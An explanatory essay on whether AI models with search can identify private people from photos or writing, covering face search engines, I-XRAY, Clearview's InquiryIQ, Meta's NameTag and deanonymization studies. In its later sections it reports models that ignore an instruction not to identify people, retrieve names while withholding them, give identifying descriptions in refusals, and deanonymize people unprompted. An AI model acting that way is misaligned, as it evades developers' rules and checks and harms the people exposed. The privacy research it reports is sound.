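| A new snapshot of the teacher at a bus stop | Helps only if the picture contains clues to who she is | Probably finds other women at bus stops | Leads to the staff page, if the engine has indexed it |
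| A copy of her staff portrait without the caption | Little help | Leads to the staff page, if the engine has indexed it | Leads to the staff page, if the engine has indexed it |
| A snapshot of the warehouse worker, who has no photograph online | May find a staff list, but not which name is hers | No picture of her to find | No picture of her to find, though it may return a lookalike |

Only face search gets from the bus stop snapshot to the teacher's name without any help from the surroundings.

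Reverse image search is most useful for public figures, because many websites copy their pictures. *ToolSmith* (2026), a system that builds new search tools for agents, provides two examples. In one, the basic agent took a misleading hint from a picture of a pageant winner, guessed "Mississippi" and looked up the wrong pageant. With a new tool that first identified her as Beatrice Luigi Gomez, it easily found the right event. In the other, the basic agent searched without knowing who was in the picture and wrongly credited a donation to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A lookup tool again corrected the mistake. But the new tools also caused errors when Google Lens returned something similar but wrong. After such an error, every later search adds accurate details about the wrong person.

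An assistant that has found the staff page through text search could also compare the snapshot with the portraits on it, which amounts to a face search limited to one school's staff. Open models would do this badly, judging by their results in verification tests, though commercial models may do better. So text search can be enough to make premise 4 false if the picture shows where to look and the assistant can compare faces and doesn't refuse to.

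### What assistants offer and what they leave out

No major general assistant seems to offer a face search of the web. PimEyes sells such a search to anyone with a credit card, so leaving it out is a choice by the assistants' developers.

Google has gone further with its new AI glasses, which it plans to sell in shops from 10 December. According to Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*, software on the wearer's phone hides bystanders' faces before an image reaches Gemini, Google's assistant. This protects people better than a refusal does because, if the redaction works, Gemini can neither recognise a face from memory nor pass it to a search tool, however the wearer words the question. Gemini could presumably still read a name badge, because Google describes redacting only faces.

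Google's policies for Android XR, its software platform for such devices, also prohibit face recognition and real-time identification of bystanders. It is less clear how Google would enforce this. Other companies' apps can get permission to use the camera, and Biometric Update found nothing in Google's documentation showing that the operating system would stop those apps from identifying faces. The automatic redaction does not cover ordinary photos and videos, so a wearer could take a picture and upload it to a face search engine.

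Developers are limited in what they can guarantee. Even if an assistant comes without a face search, its user can run one separately and paste in the results, or another developer can connect the same model to a face search engine.

### I-XRAY and InquiryIQ

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined Meta's camera glasses, PimEyes and a language model in a project called I-XRAY. The glasses supplied a picture of a stranger, and PimEyes matched the face and returned web pages. The language model read those pages and picked out a likely name and other personal details. The students presented the project as a warning and did not release their code.

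In I-XRAY, PimEyes identified the face, and the language model only gathered text from the pages PimEyes found. A patient person could have done the same by reading those pages. I-XRAY therefore does not show that a language model can recognise strangers, though news of it may have given some people that impression. Its contribution was to make it faster to go from seeing a face to reading about the person. We also can't learn much from a demonstration about how often the method fails.

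Clearview AI's InquiryIQ divides the work in a similar way. Biometric Update, drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes an experimental agent that starts after a law enforcement user has run a Clearview face search. The agent takes information from the results, searches the web and opens pages. It then builds what Clearview calls a "Candidate Graph" of possible identities and associates, and compiles possible addresses, phone numbers, employers, aliases and arrest histories.

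InquiryIQ can also run Clearview's face recognition on photographs it finds during its research, which I-XRAY's language model could not do. If it finds a party photograph of the person under investigation, it could search for the friend standing next to them, although nobody submitted the friend's picture.

Each extra face search can also return faces of strangers. Suppose Clearview's index contains 70 billion faces and its software wrongly accepts one comparison in 100 billion, which would be a very low false match rate. A search would then return an average of 0.7 wrong faces. If the agent searched for 30 more faces, it would collect about 21 wrong ones, and some of those could enter the graph as possible associates.

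According to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and argues that automation could create clearer records of how investigators found their information. That would depend on what the tool records, and Biometric Update points out that a useful audit might need every source, photograph and secondary face match, including the identities that the agent rejected. The interface displays a warning that its information can be inaccurate, and investigators who accept the information must attest that they have verified it independently. Independent verification may be difficult for someone who sees only the finished graph.

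Clearview told WIRED that InquiryIQ is an internal prototype, that it has never pitched or shipped the tool to customers, and that law enforcement has never used it. The company said it had no current plans to release the tool "in its current form", which does not rule out releasing a different version.

### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Meta has explored building face recognition into its own glasses but has not released it. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses, contained dormant code for a feature called NameTag. Horne (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had added core components as early as January but said it was still exploring the technology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the software was on 50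 million phones. Meta removed it within days. In *VICTORY*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public outcry for the removal.

NameTag would have been a face search rather than parametric recognition. An analysis of the code found that the system would turn a face into a biometric signature and compare it with "faceprints" in a database on the wearer's phone, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). The threat to strangers depends on whose faceprints the phone holds. If they belong to the wearer's contacts, the feature mostly helps people who forget names. But a lawsuit against Meta cites reports that employees described a version that could recognise the wearer's Meta connections or people with public Instagram accounts. A gallery of public Instagram accounts would include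 many private individuals and their names, though not our teacher unless she had such an account.

Two families, one in Illinois and one in California, brought that lawsuit in September. They allege that Meta used their Facebook and Instagram photographs to develop NameTag, though WIRED could not at first determine where the faceprints came from. PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026) reports that Meta says the suit has no merit, nothing has shipped to consumers, and the company is "not building a universal face database". A database limited to public Instagram accounts might be consistent with that last claim.

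It is unclear whether Meta hides faces from its assistant, as Google says it does with its own. In October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta whether its glasses blur faces and licence plates in certain AI interactions, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*. They asked for an answer by 26 November.

### Identifying people from text alone

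Researchers have measured much more carefully how well agents identify people from written clues. These experiments involve no faces, but they show what a model can do with text search, which ordinary assistants already have.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that are easy to confuse because both connect Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to the professional network LinkedIn.

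In the first, they took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and it didn't name nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In the second experiment, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account in a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users instead of on the live web. A program turned summaries of the profiles into embeddings and picked the 100 closest candidates. One model chose the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model gave the choice a confidence score. This is much like a face search, with a gallery of writing instead of faces and a threshold on the confidence score.

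| Method | People found at 90% precision | People found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method, without a language model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then models with low reasoning effort in the final check | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embeddings, then models with high reasoning effort in the final check | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Aufschläger and colleagues attribute the 55% figure to agents, but it comes from this fixed procedure, which did not require searching the web. The task was also closed-set, since every person had an account in the pool. Embeddings alone produced a useful shortlist but were poor at selecting the right person with confidence, and most of the improvement at 99% precision came from the reasoning models.

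A larger pool made the task only a little harder. At 90% precision, the full procedure found 68.3% of the people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in a pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45% in a pool of a million.

The people in both experiments had publicly linked their accounts, so they may have been less careful about anonymity than most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the share of people found, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common for other people. Even if that is true, wrong names could outnumber correct ones in practice, as with photographs of strangers. If the web held enough information to identify only 100 people out of 1,000, the web agent's success and error rates from the first experiment would produce 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones.

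Models with web search have been tested on interviews with people who may have expected anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how professionals use AI, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists mentioned at least one published work. Models with web search matched six of these 24 interviews to specific publications, each in about four minutes and for less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which have one author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the choice to those authors. Lermen and colleagues later judged that their own agent had identified nine out of 33 scientists from the same collection. Neither study had the scientists' confirmed identities to check its results against.

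The rate was much lower across the whole collection of 1,250 interviews, where *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most people's work leaves no public trace online as distinctive as a thesis. The agents may have missed some identifiable people, and a few of the 43 matches could be wrong.

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents linked anonymous records to individuals during otherwise harmless tasks, and did so more often when told to. The study also used a version of a well-known test that matches film ratings to people. With the least information provided, agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

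### The same models with and without search

Wen and Li also come closest to testing premise 4 directly. To check answers reliably, they used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and tested whether 15 combinations of model and settings could name the person. Four of the models were tested both with and without web search.

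The five best combinations all used search and identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Without search, three open models still identified between 15% and 28%, and GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. The three open models must have relied on what they had learnt in training.

Search also made them more confident. Kimi K3 gave high-confidence answers for 39.4% of the interviews with search and only 12.3% without it. More than 93% of its high-confidence answers without search were still correct, so a user who trusts only confident answers would get far fewer names from this model without search, but they would be about as reliable. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, by contrast, labeled a larger share of its answers high-confidence without search, and its precision at the highest confidence level fell from 99% to 55%.

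The order of the searches helps show where the names came from. In 22.4% of all interviews, Kimi K3 correctly identified the person and had searched for the name before any search result could have supplied it. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after the name had appeared in the results. When the researchers reran the first group without search, Kimi K3 still named 81% of the people correctly, compared with 25% of the second group. Search can therefore find a name that the model could not give from memory, or confirm one that it could give only tentatively.

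The second use could matter for faces as well. When Webster and Furon tested GPT-4o on public figures, its suggestions often included the right name, but a user could not tell which one it was. An assistant that could look up pictures of each candidate might rule out most of the wrong ones. For somebody like the regional actor, whose face a model may associate only weakly with a name, a search tool could find evidence to support the right name. It would not help with the teacher if her name never appeared among the suggestions.

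### From written clues to photographs

The success rates for text do not apply to photographs, mainly because a typical snapshot contains far fewer facts about a person. Each artificial interview has about 800 words of answers, with details of the person's career and projects. The bus stop snapshot may show a town, the person's approximate age and a coat.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues found that matching worked much better with more clues. They split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more in common. Most snapshots probably contain few clues, so they are closer to the one-film case.

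Users can supply the missing facts. If someone uploads a picture of a woman and adds that she gave a talk about bats at the town library last Tuesday, a text search may find her name in the library's programme, and the face hardly matters. The argument covers only a single photograph with no other information, but people who ask about a stranger often know where and when they saw them.

The hardest part in the artificial interviews was getting the right page, and that probably does apply to photographs. Models named the person correctly in 91.2% of cases once the name had appeared in the search results. But even the best combination retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the people, all of whom had publicised themselves online. For a private individual, the search may have nothing to retrieve. Even a staff list that contains the right name may not be enough, as in the warehouse worker's case.

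There seems to be no published test that compares how well the same assistant names private individuals from photographs with and without its tools. Luo and colleagues tested models with web search on and off, but they measured how precisely a model could work out where a picture was taken. The examples from *ToolSmith* involve public figures. *MultiPriv* comes closer by testing whether models can link scattered images and documents to the same individual, but it measures how they reason about evidence rather than how they search for it. It also counts refusals as failures, so a model with a low score may still be able to make the link.

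A proper test would use new photographs of volunteers whose names are known, including some with no pictures online. Researchers would run the same model with no tools, then with text search, reverse image search and face search in turn, and count both right and wrong names. Until somebody does this, estimates of how much text search helps a model name private individuals have to rely on the experiments with writing.

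### Finding a name and withholding it

Developers can instruct an assistant not to identify people, but an assistant with search may find the name before declining to give it. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on 143 of their interviews that at least one model had previously solved. The instruction reduced average accuracy across 12 combinations of model and settings from 75.1% to 21.6%. Some models rarely followed it. Llama 4 Maverick still named somebody in 139 of the 143 cases and was right in just under half.

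In 37% of the replies that withheld a name, the model had retrieved it during its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, but it had retrieved the person's name for 62% of the interviews. A developer that checks only the final answers would rate the model as perfectly safe, even though the name could still be in its search records.

Replies that didn't name the person could also help identify them. In 58% of these replies, the model still gave a detailed description, with information such as the person's occupation, institution and field of research. Similarly, an assistant shown a photograph might decline to name the teacher but say that she appears to teach Year 4 at a particular school. The user could then find her name on the school's staff page.
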